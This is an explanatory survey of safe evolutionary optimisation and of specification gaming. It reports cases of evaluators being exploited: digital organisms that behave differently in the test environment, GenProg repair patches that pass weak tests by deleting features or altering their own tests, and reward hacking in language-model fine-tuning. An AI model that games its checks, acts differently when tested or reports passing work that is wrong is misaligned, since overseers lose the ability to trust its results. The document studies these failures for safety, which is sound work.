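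One problem had a single peak, and only the top 5% of the square was safe. Violation avoidance did about as well as ignoring safety, and usually made only slightly fewer unsafe evaluations. The modified Gaussian-process methods found better candidates than the originals but tested more unsafe ones. Extra seeds made most of the Gaussian-process methods safer by giving them more data to fit. They made both evolutionary algorithms less safe, because the population size equalled the number of seeds and a larger population explored more.

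The other problem had four peaks, one higher than the rest. At the lower threshold, a safe path joined three peaks, including the highest. At the higher threshold, unsafe ground surrounded every peak.

When all the seeds lay around the isolated peak, none of the algorithms reached the highest peak. When ten seeds lay around two other peaks, violation avoidance found the highest peak even at the higher threshold, where no safe path led to it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the seeds. Crossover probably helped too, because the two groups of seeds were near (−2.9, 2.7) and (2.7, −2.9), and a child that takes one coordinate from each parent can land very close to the highest peak at (−2.9, −2.9). Crossover is unlikely to get so close to the best solution in one step when the search is over a controller with thousands of interacting weights.

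SafeOpt and Safe-UCB hardly improved on their seeds in the four-peak problem. The researchers had set L to the steepest slope anywhere in the square, and the slopes near the corners are far steeper than those around the peaks. The slope reaches about 244 at one corner, so a candidate scoring 24 points above the threshold would get a safe radius of only 0.1.

The results so far come from runs without a limit on unsafe evaluations. When none were allowed, a run stopped at its first unsafe evaluation. Under this rule, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB efficiently reached the top of the single peak. On the four-peak problem, the two modified methods did best, and violation avoidance did much worse than it had without the limit because its first unsafe evaluation came early.

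In "Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?", Kim and colleagues cautiously conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general, but could become so with methods that screen candidates before testing. They also write that the algorithm that ignored safety did not do that badly. The test problems may have helped it, because the objective and the safety function were the same, so climbing towards higher scores also led away from danger. For a cleaning robot that scores more by driving faster, climbing towards higher scores leads towards danger.

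### Safe CMA-ES

The original SafeOpt checks candidates on a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With 20 values per setting, two settings give 400 grid points and five give 3.2 million. Uchida and colleagues wanted a method that could handle more settings, so they added a safe region to CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that adapts both the size and the shape of its noise. CMA-ES draws each generation from a Gaussian distribution with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C, which describes how far the candidates spread in each direction. Safe CMA-ES works as follows:

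1. It places m at the safe seed with the best score. It then reduces σ, if necessary, until about 90% of new candidates would fall within that seed's safe radius. If the radius is 2 in the units of the original distribution, this means multiplying σ by 0.66 with 5 settings and by 0.38 with 20.
2. It rewrites every candidate x in the distribution's own coordinates, z = C^(−1/2)(x − m)/σ. A distance of 1 now means one standard deviation in any direction.
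3. It fits a Gaussian process to the safety values of the candidates from the last five generations and looks for the steepest slope of the fitted surface near m. This slope is the estimate of L.
4. It gives each recent safe candidate a radius (h − s(x))/L. If there are several safety functions, it uses the smallest of the radii they give.
5. It draws new candidates. If one falls outside every safe radius, the algorithm moves it in a straight line towards the safe candidate whose region is closest, and stops at the edge. For example, a candidate 5 units from a safe one with radius 2 moves to a distance of 2.
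6. It evaluates the candidates, updates m, σ and C as ordinary CMA-ES does, and returns to step 2.

The change of coordinates can enlarge the safe region considerably. Suppose danger rises by 1 for each unit of the first setting and by 10 for each unit of the second, and a candidate's danger is 5 below the threshold. In ordinary coordinates L is about 10, so the safe radius is about 0.5 in every direction. If the search has learned to spread its candidates ten times as widely in the first setting as in the second, the safe region extends 3.5 in the first setting and 0.35 in the second, and its area is about five times as large.

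The estimate of L may still be too low, as in the example where a radius of 3 allowed a value of 6.5. Candidates that the algorithm has moved are then especially likely to be unsafe, because they sit exactly at the edge of the estimated region. Uchida and colleagues therefore made the algorithm raise its estimate when it has little data, and raise it again whenever candidates turn out to be unsafe. If a quarter of a generation is unsafe, this second correction multiplies L by about 1.8. The correction shrinks after a generation with no unsafe candidates. It can prevent repeated unsafe evaluations, but since it starts only after one has happened, it cannot prevent the first.

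The researchers tested the method on four artificial functions with 5 and 20 settings, using 10 safe seeds and 50 trials for each problem. In one experiment, candidates with scores in the worse half of the search space were unsafe, and each trial had 1,000 evaluations. With 5 settings, more than 75% of trials had no unsafe evaluations. With 20 settings, the method tested some unsafe candidates on two of the functions, but only early in the search. CMA-ES with violation avoidance did not have significantly fewer unsafe evaluations than plain CMA-ES.

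In a longer experiment, a candidate was unsafe if its first setting was above zero, and the best candidate lay exactly on that limit. The trials ran for up to 50,000 evaluations with 5 settings and 200,000 with 20. Safe CMA-ES had a median of zero unsafe evaluations on every problem, while the other methods kept making them throughout. Safe CMA-ES was slower on most of the functions, and on one with 20 settings it needed almost twice as many evaluations.

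These results are good for robots that can be replaced, but less reassuring for a patient, because up to a quarter of the shorter trials with 5 settings could have included an accident. A median of zero also allows for accidents in almost half of the trials.

### Switching drugs on and off

When choices are yes or no, such as whether to include each of 50 drugs in a treatment, the distance between two candidates is the number of choices on which they differ. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026) built a safe region from this kind of distance in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*.

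The algorithm keeps a probability for each bit, draws two candidates per generation, and shifts the probabilities towards the better one. It estimates L as the largest change in predicted safety from flipping one bit. If a treatment is 3 units below its toxicity limit and no single flip changes toxicity by more than 1 unit, up to three flips are safe. When a new candidate is too far from every safe one, the algorithm flips some of the candidate's bits back, choosing those that give the most probable result.

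A high estimate of L can halt such a search, because flipping even one bit of any safe candidate might exceed the limit. The algorithm then lowers L until at least one safe candidate can change by one bit. For example, if the safest candidate is 2 units below the limit and the estimate of L is 3, the algorithm lowers L to 2 and allows a flip that could exceed the limit by 1 if the first estimate was right. It lowers L to keep the search moving and has no new evidence that the flip is safe.

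In 25 trials per problem with 10, 25 or 50 bits, the method avoided unsafe evaluations when high-scoring candidates were also safe. When scores and safety conflicted, it still found the best safe candidate, while the comparison methods often had runs stopped for reaching 100 unsafe evaluations. Its one clear failure was on a 50-bit problem called LeadingOnes, which scores a candidate by the number of ones before its first zero. There it stayed safe but ran out of evaluations before finding the best candidate.

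Both safety functions counted the ones in part of the string. This suited the model that predicted safety, which on 50-bit strings added up a separate effect for each bit. Such a model cannot represent two drugs that are harmless separately but toxic together, which is one of the main dangers a doctor would want to avoid.

### Where a safe region ends

Even with a perfect value of L, a search like SafeOpt can only reach candidates connected to a seed by a chain of safe candidates. Suppose a walking robot is stable at a slow walk and at a fast run but falls at every speed in between. If the seeds are all slow walks and speed is the only setting, the search will never find the run. It will return the best gait it can reach safely, which may be much worse than the best safe gait. To do better, someone has to accept a fall, provide a running gait as a seed, or find another setting that can be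 varied to get from the walk to the run safely.

Sudden jumps in danger cause a different problem. A robot that brakes at the top of the stairs may stop just in time at 0.50 metres per second and fall at 0.51. If s is the force of its impact, s jumps from zero to a large value, and no finite L can bound how fast it changes. Uchida and colleagues leave discontinuous safety functions to future work on safe CMA-ES. The designer can sometimes measure something smoother, such as how far from the edge the robot stopped, which shrinks gradually as speed rises and gives a warning before the fall.

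Both methods by Uchida and colleagues also assume that the measurements contain no noise and that an unsafe evaluation still produces a result. A real robot that falls down the stairs, for example, may not send back its last readings. Violation avoidance requires only a record that the candidate was unsafe.

All the experiments with safe regions described here, and the one on lethal environments, used artificial functions. This is understandable, since comparing algorithms on real robots could mean destroying 30 of them in each of 100 runs. But artificial functions are usually smooth, and their designers know exactly where the unsafe regions are. Kim and colleagues say researchers still need to learn how the landscapes of real safe optimisation problems differ from those of artificial ones.

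### Small mutations on a physical robot

Lehman notes that in some robotics domains most mutations of a working solution produce degenerate and possibly damaging behaviour. Researchers usually protect each physical robot with safeguards designed for that machine or task, and Lehman thinks they are unlikely to publish the damage that still occurs. This makes it hard to know whether 0.1% is a realistic risk per evaluation. He suggests simulating the problem first, for example with mazes that contain deep holes or fragile objects.

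One way to reduce the danger is to keep offspring close to parents known to be safe. Lehman points to methods that look for regions where solutions tolerate mutation, adapt the mutations, or force changes in a controller's behaviour to be small. Most of these methods had other purposes, and he suggests adapting them for safety. They rely on the assumption that larger changes in behaviour are more likely to be harmful. Marchesini and colleagues follow the same idea by mutating a weight less if the controller's outputs in unsafe states are sensitive to it.

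Distance in weights is a poor guide here, because a tiny change to one weight may alter what the robot does while a large change to another may have no effect. Limiting the change in behaviour is better, but it still ignores how close the parent is to danger. If the limit is 50 newtons, a parent that presses on furniture with 20 leaves its offspring plenty of room, but even a small change may be too much when the parent presses with 49. Over many generations, small steps can bring a population close to the limit, especially if pressing harder cleans better. The safe radius deals with this by shrinking as a candidate approaches the limit.

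A search that uses smaller mutations may also need more evaluations. Suppose halving the mutation size reduces the risk of an accident in each evaluation from 1% to 0.3%, but the search now needs 4,000 evaluations instead of 1,000. The expected number of accidents then rises from 10 to 12.

A robot's safety function can also change during the search. Motors wear out, so a gait that was safe in the first week, including an original seed, may be unsafe in the fourth. Safe CMA-ES partly allows for this because it uses only results from the last five generations. A method that uses every old result would need to retest some of them.

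### Knowing what counts as unsafe

Every method here needs a way to measure danger. A search that limits only contact force will treat a controller as safe if it gently pushes a bottle of bleach off a shelf. The previous section raised the same problem for the returned solution, but the firm can inspect that one controller before installing it. During a search on a real robot, the firm may not discover that a constraint is missing until an accident happens.

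Lehman sees three ways to learn what is unsafe: an accurate model of the world that can identify catastrophes, labelled examples of every cause of danger, or experience under an overseer who steps in before harm occurs. The first two need extensive domain knowledge and the third needs a person's time, so he suspects that safe exploration is impossible without some human oversight. If each of 10,000 evaluations takes two minutes, an overseer would have to watch for about 333 hours.

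Lehman suggests borrowing a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a person first blocks an agent's unsafe actions and a model then learns from these decisions to block them automatically. An evolutionary search could use such a model while it tests controllers on a robot. This would remove most of the need for human supervision, but the model would have learned from the behaviour of early generations, and later ones may find dangerous actions that no one has yet had to block.

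## How selection exploits a faulty fitness function

Screening candidates for danger, like scoring them for performance, works only if the evaluator is accurate. An evolutionary search tends to find any candidates that the evaluator scores incorrectly.

The result is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a candidate scores highly without the intended behaviour. Nothing in the process needs to want a high score, as with the controller that covered its dirt sensor, although both names suggest deliberate cheating. Variation is blind, but the evaluator overrates some candidates and selection gives them extra offspring. If the offspring inherit the traits that caused the error, the evaluator overrates them too.

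### From a small error to Goodhart's law

Write a candidate's score as

m(x) = v(x) + e(x)

where v is what the candidate is really worth and e is the evaluator's error. If offspring inherit both parts unchanged, one round of roulette selection changes the population's average error by

Δē = Cov(m, e)/m̄ = (Cov(v, e) + Var(e))/m̄

where m̄ is the average score. If the errors have nothing to do with real worth, the first term is zero and the change is Var(e)/m̄. This is positive whenever the errors differ at all, even if they average zero at the start.

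Suppose four controllers are each worth 10, but the evaluator scores them 14, 10, 10 and 6. The variance of the errors is 8, so after one round of selection the average error is expected to rise from 0 to 0.8. This raises the average score to 10.8, and an engineer who looked only at the scores would think the controllers had improved when none had.

Errors that overrate candidates accumulate only if they are heritable. If a sensor is just noisy, a lucky controller's offspring are no luckier than others, although the winner's score is still probably too high. If a controller's own behaviour triggers a scoring bug, its offspring tend to inherit that behaviour and benefit from the same bug. Errors that underrate candidates mostly stay hidden, because those candidates leave few descendants and nobody investigates them.

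Lehman connects the problem with Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. In one of his examples, a French colonial programme in Hanoi paid people for rat tails to exterminate rats, but this led people to farm rats instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of models trained by reinforcement learning, traces their reward hacking to the same law.

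Evolutionary search can find faults in a fitness function partly because it tries so many candidates. Suppose one controller in every 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it the top score, and the score is accurate for the rest. An engineer who tests 100 random controllers has a 99% chance of missing the bug. A search that tries 20,000 has about an 86% chance of hitting it, and selection can then spread the controllers that trigger it.

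A score can be wrong because the objective omits something, because the evaluator has a bug, or because candidates behave differently in the test than in use. The collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues contains a detailed case of each.

### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies of virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that controlled their joints. To evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement.

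The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they came down, which took them further. If we measure velocity at the centre of the body, a pole 10 metres tall averages 0.5 metres per second by toppling, because its centre lands about 5 metres away. A 12-metre pole averages 0.6. Every mutation that adds height therefore raises the score, whereas a leg doesn't help until the network moves it well.

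Anyone who watched these creatures could see the problem. The simulator had calculated the falls correctly, but the objective did not require a creature to move under its own power. Sims changed the evaluation so that it started scoring movement only after each body had used up its initial potential energy.

Such a patch can leave another omission in place. Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. The scores of some very tall creatures improved nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The creature kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air.

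### Zero force on a landing aircraft

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Programs scored well for stopping the aircraft with little mechanical stress on it or on the hook, cable and pilot.

Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does. The simulator treated zero force as zero stress and gave these controllers a perfect score. On a real carrier, they would have subjected the aircraft and its pilot to an enormous force.

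Feldt's objective was reasonable, but the arithmetic was faulty. He found the error because the scores were too good to believe. An error that made the stress look 10% lower than it was would also have given some controllers an advantage, but he would have had much less reason to look for it.

### Organisms that stopped copying in the test

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, the self-copying programs described earlier, at high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to keep copying speed from improving so that he could study robustness to mutation separately. After every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

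Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms now stopped copying when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement. In the main environment, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves quickly.

The organisms needed no concept of a test to evolve this behaviour, which Lehman and colleagues compare to playing dead in front of a predator. Some mutations happened to make copying depend on the input, and the system deleted fast mutants unless they had this dependence.

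Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. Copying speeds still rose, because some organisms performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage as the organisms ran and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

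These cases needed different repairs. Debugging the simulator would not have stopped Sims's creatures from falling. As long as Ofria's organisms could recognise the test from its inputs, a stricter limit on replication speed would not have helped.

### What the anecdotes leave out

The collection does not show how often selection exploits a fault. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, with the contributors as co-authors. They wanted surprises, so the collection excludes searches that did what their designers expected. Nobody knows how many searches the 90 submissions were drawn from.

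Other biases make gaming look rarer than it is. Lehman points out that a failed fitness function looks like the experimenter's own mistake. Researchers usually correct the function before running the experiment they publish, and often never report the failure. They can also miss gaming, especially when the exploit is subtler than a falling tower. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that users of AlphaEvolve, a search in which a language model writes the mutations, still encountered gaming frequently.

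Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably the gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. This is an informed opinion, but it comes from people who were collecting surprises. They also warn that hindsight bias makes each fault look obvious once someone has explained it. A designer who thinks Sims should have foreseen the falling creatures may be too confident about their own fitness function.

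### Two correct repairs out of 105

GenProg, an automated program repair tool, evolves changes to faulty software, and its fitness function is the number of tests that the changed software passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. This passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order.

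GenProg's developers had also run it on 105 defects in large programs and reported repairs for 55 of them. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined all 414 patches behind that claim. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. Of the 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct.

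They did the same for RSRepair, which makes random changes instead of using a genetic search, and for another system, AE. They also built a system, Kali, that can only remove functionality. The table gives the number of defects with at least one qualifying patch.

| System | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
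| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Because of faults in its evaluator, GenProg accepted 304 patches that failed its own test suite. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it reported a normal exit. This let through 137 wrong patches out of 155. For the programming language PHP, the evaluator ran its test script on the same copy of PHP that GenProg had changed. A patch could therefore alter the result of its own test, which comes close to reward tampering. Some crashes also counted as passes.

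The 105 plausible but wrong patches passed because the tests were incomplete. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion. In a typical case, one test triggers a bug in a feature that no other test uses, so removing the feature makes every test pass. One patch left a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff and reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely.

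Human reviewers had not caught this. An earlier study found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues think this result makes more sense given that most of the patches only delete something.

The researchers then repaired the evaluator, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those as well, GenProg produced no patches. One likely reason it found no correct patches for these defects is that it could rarely have built one. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have built only 3 of those patches.

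Evolution itself contributed little to the problem, since random search and plain deletion gave similar results. For most defects only one test failed at the start, so a candidate either passed that test or gained nothing, and the genetic search had no intermediate steps to build on. The counts therefore measure how often a search finds a wrong answer that passes a weak test, not how much worse many generations of selection would make the problem.

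Long, one of the researchers, recalled ten years later in a talk of the same title that the paper was originally meant to introduce a new repair algorithm. Reviewers' comments turned it into a study of plausibility and correctness. Without those comments, the count might have remained unpublished, as Lehman says many failed fitness functions do.

Later research broadly supports the distinction. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) reports that, for many repair systems, most accepted patches fail on cases outside the test suite, though newer systems use search spaces that contain more patches that are correct. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) describes attempts to generate extra tests automatically and to predict from a patch's code whether it is correct. For *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program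 Repair* (2025), two people still inspected every plausible patch by hand. The paper defines precision as the number of defects with a correct patch divided by the number with a plausible one. By this measure, GenProg's precision was 2 out of 18, or 11%.

### Unintended and harmful

Specification gaming is a failure to do what the designer intended. This differs from doing harm, and either can occur without the other.

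| | Harms nobody | Can harm somebody |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Sims's later creatures walk and swim in simulation | A search for images that fool a vision system finds them |
| Unintended | Sims's early creatures fall over in simulation | GenProg's libtiff patch passes the tests and reopens a security hole |

Lehman describes work by Nguyen and colleagues in which a single search run produced a varied set of images that a neural network confidently misidentified. Later research showed that such images can endanger people who rely on vision systems. The fitness function had no fault for selection to exploit, and a more accurate one would only have produced images that fooled the network better.

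If safety means doing what the designer intends, the search for fooling images is a success. It is also a success if someone uses its results to find and fix a network's weaknesses, though the same images would be just as useful to an attacker.

Even the intended behaviour can be hard to determine. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of GenProg's 105 defects were not bugs, because the developers had changed the program's behaviour on purpose. In one anecdote, physicists and the team running a search for them had both assumed a requirement that neither had written down. The physicists supplied a model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the search minimised the energy by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physics model had allowed this.

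Whether a program is exploiting a flaw may also depend on whose intentions we consider. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that often played its first move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The network did exactly what its designers wanted if their aim was to win, but it exploited a flaw in the tournament if the teacher wanted the students to write programs that play well.

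Whether a result is harmful depends on who bears the loss. A bank may want a formula that predicts repayment accurately, and the most accurate formula may use an applicant's race or something closely related to it. The bank gets what it specified, but applicants who had no part in choosing the fitness function bear the loss. Asking the engineers is enough to find out whether a result was intended, but judging whether it is safe also requires considering people who have never heard of the search.

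### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is well known for reward hacking, so it would be useful to know whether evolution does it less. Most of the direct evidence comes from the fine-tuning of language models, and the main experiment is by Qiu and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer briefly, using the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

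The shortest correct answer to "Name one primary color" might be "Red", but any three characters earn the same reward because the objective doesn't measure whether the answer is right.

They compared their evolution strategy with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Designers often add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. They usually measure this movement by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's output probabilities have not changed. The table gives averages over four runs for each setting. The rewards are evidently rescaled, because R itself is never above zero.

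| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Gaming observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. The evolution strategy never did, even with no penalty.

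This evidence is encouraging but thin. Zero cases in eight runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 31%. The averages exclude models that gamed the reward, so they do not show whether the evolution strategy reached scores at which nonsense gives an advantage. The task also somewhat favours honest answers, because a model has to know how long each answer is to print the right number of symbols, and the easiest way to know that may be to know the answer.

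Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many perturbed models makes a narrow exploit unattractive, for the reason given in the two-peaks example. They add that GRPO explores by choosing words at random, so it has many chances to find a single word or symbol that earns a high reward. Their evolution strategy perturbs the weights and always takes each model's most likely next word. If the original model prints a nonsense symbol once in 1,000 samples, GRPO will soon sample it and can reinforce it, whereas the evolution strategy produces it only if a perturbation makes it the most likely output. They say their broader explanation, that noise in the weights smooths the reward landscape, still needs direct evidence.

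The update rule also reduces the effect of rare exploits. Suppose one of 30 perturbed models finds an exploit and the other 29 tie. After the algorithm standardises the scores, that model's score is √29, or about 5.4. With Qiu and colleagues' step length of σ/2, the central model moves only 0.5 × 5.4/30, or 9%, of the way towards it. A genetic algorithm would copy the whole model into the next generation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes populations of up to 1,048,576. In a population that large, an exploit found by one in a million perturbations would appear in about 65% of generations, but each appearance would move the central model even less.

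None of this stops an exploit that works over a wide range of weights. An evolution strategy did game the reward in Langlois and Everitt's experiment with a supervisor.

There are also reasons to doubt the comparison with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code for the evolution strategy and a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight combinations of model and task. On the arithmetic puzzle that both teams used, they obtained very different results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

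| Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |

Abdi and colleagues say the difference may come from the GRPO implementation, the settings or how each team measured accuracy. If GRPO was working badly in the first study's puzzle experiments, it may also have underperformed in the brevity test.

The evolution strategy also damaged abilities that the training did not reward. Accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10% from its peak and kept falling after the puzzle score levelled off.

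Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that an evolution strategy given enough iterations beat GRPO on all four of their tasks, though it also changed the model more outside the task it was trained on. Training on mathematics with the evolution strategy changed the model's output on chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. After training on all four tasks in turn, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had fallen by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3.

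Their explanation is drift. The score hardly depends on most directions in which the weights can move, so the updates in those directions are essentially random. With d parameters, T iterations, N perturbed copies and step length α, a random walk should cover a distance of

α√(dT/N)

For the model, with about 4 billion parameters, 30 copies and α = 0.00075, the distance predicted from chance alone is 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00, so chance would produce almost all of the movement.

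Drift matters for safety because it can change behaviour that nobody scored, as with the robot that stopped braking. It isn't the same as gaming, since a model can forget chemistry without exploiting anything, or exploit a reward while changing very little. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of the updates changed much more in runs that hacked the reward than in clean runs. They delayed the hacking by confining updates to directions taken from clean training. Their results don't show that evolution strategies must hack more because they move further, since the study concerned reinforcement learning and most of an evolution strategy's extra movement is unrelated to the reward.

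The extent of the forgetting is in dispute. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that other abilities largely survived under suitable settings, and attributed the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. (Abdi and colleagues had trained on 200 examples per task.) They also counted how often at least one of several sampled answers was correct. With 16 and 32 samples, GRPO did worse than the original model in 15 of 18 comparisons in the easier of their two settings, while the evolution strategy did better than the original on average. GRPO had the larger gains when the model gave only one answer.

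Ba and colleagues' result suggests that GRPO concentrates on fewer ways of earning the reward. If one of those ways is an exploit, this concentration could help the exploit take over faster. This is speculative, because they measured how many problems the models solved, not how often the models gamed the reward.

The question will matter more as the methods spread to larger models. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) tested evolution strategies in 14 fine-tuning settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They compared two evolution strategies with each other, so their results are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. But their analysis shows that the less computationally demanding perturbations used at this scale still follow a version of the averaged score, so the argument about narrow exploits should apply there too.

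There may be no general answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompts, and uses a small worked example to show that the behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring fault is. Evolution strategies and GRPO both change weights, but they explore differently, so the behaviour each favours could well depend on the fault's location too. A better experiment than the brevity test would plant several known exploits in one reward function, some needing precise weights and others not, and compare runs at the same score to count how many from each method end in each exploit.

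## Diversity, novelty and open-ended search

Candidates that exploit a scoring fault can spread through a whole population because every candidate competes on the same score. Some evolutionary algorithms instead favour candidates that behave differently from the rest. A varied population might retain solutions that do the intended task alongside those that exploit the fault. But searching for new behaviour also makes the results harder to predict.

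### Searching for difference

Suppose a robot is scored on how close it gets, in a straight line, to its charging dock. A robot that drives into a dead end beside the dock scores higher than one that has just started on the longer route that reaches it, so selection favours the dead end. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that objectives can misdirect a search in this way. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is as a guide to reaching it.

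Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective:

1. The designer chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that the evaluator records for each candidate. For the robot, this might be the position where it stops.
2. The algorithm measures how far each candidate's description is from those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
3. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μᵢ, or ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
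4. The most novel candidates reproduce. Some also join the archive, so the search gains little by returning to old behaviour.

Suppose k = 2 and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (8, 6), in metres. A robot that stops at (1, 1) has a novelty of 1, while one that stops at (4, 3) has a novelty of about 4.4. Once two robots have stopped at (4, 3), a third that stops there has a novelty of zero. Novelty search did significantly better than searching for the objective in Lehman and Stanley's maze and two-legged walking tasks.

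Novelty search with local competition reintroduces the performance score, but compares each candidate only with others that behave similarly. A robot that stops by the window, for example, has to outscore only the other robots that stop near the window. Lehman and Stanley used this method in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* to evolve a wide variety of virtual creatures in a single run, whereas selection on performance alone tends to converge on whichever body is easiest to exploit.

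*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells. The algorithm starts with some random candidates and places each in the cell that matches its behaviour. It then picks an occupant at random, mutates it and evaluates the offspring. If the offspring's cell is empty, or its occupant has a lower score, the offspring takes the cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards the offspring.

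Novelty search returns an unranked collection of behaviours. Local competition returns a collection in which each member does well compared with its neighbours, and MAP-Elites returns the best candidate found for each cell. The last two are called quality diversity methods.

Having many solutions can help with safety. A robot with a damaged leg can search the grid of gaits produced by MAP-Elites for one that doesn't use that leg. One team that used MAP-Elites for this purpose expected the cell for walking with no feet on the ground to stay empty, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot walked on its elbows.

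The solutions may be less varied than they look, though. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the solutions in the cells probably have similar genotypes, even when their behaviour differs widely. If so, 1,000 cells could hold 1,000 variants of one design that share a flaw. The method also needs many evaluations, which is a disadvantage when each evaluation can break something.

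### What "misspecified" could mean

A fitness function is misspecified when it fails to express what the engineer wanted. Novelty search has no function meant to express this, because it rewards behaviour for differing from past behaviour, which hardly anybody wants for its own sake.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes the ideal objective of a search, which is what the experimenter hopes to get, from its explicit incentives, which are what selection rewards. The ideal objective normally includes that nobody is harmed. In an ordinary search, the experimenter translates the objective directly into incentives and can make mistakes in doing so.

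In an open-ended search, meant to keep producing new kinds of things, the incentives are more like a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something worthwhile. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, not intelligence itself, yet it produced human intelligence. If it had produced only bacteria, someone hoping for intelligence would have guessed wrong about where those pressures lead, rather than mistranslated a goal into incentives.

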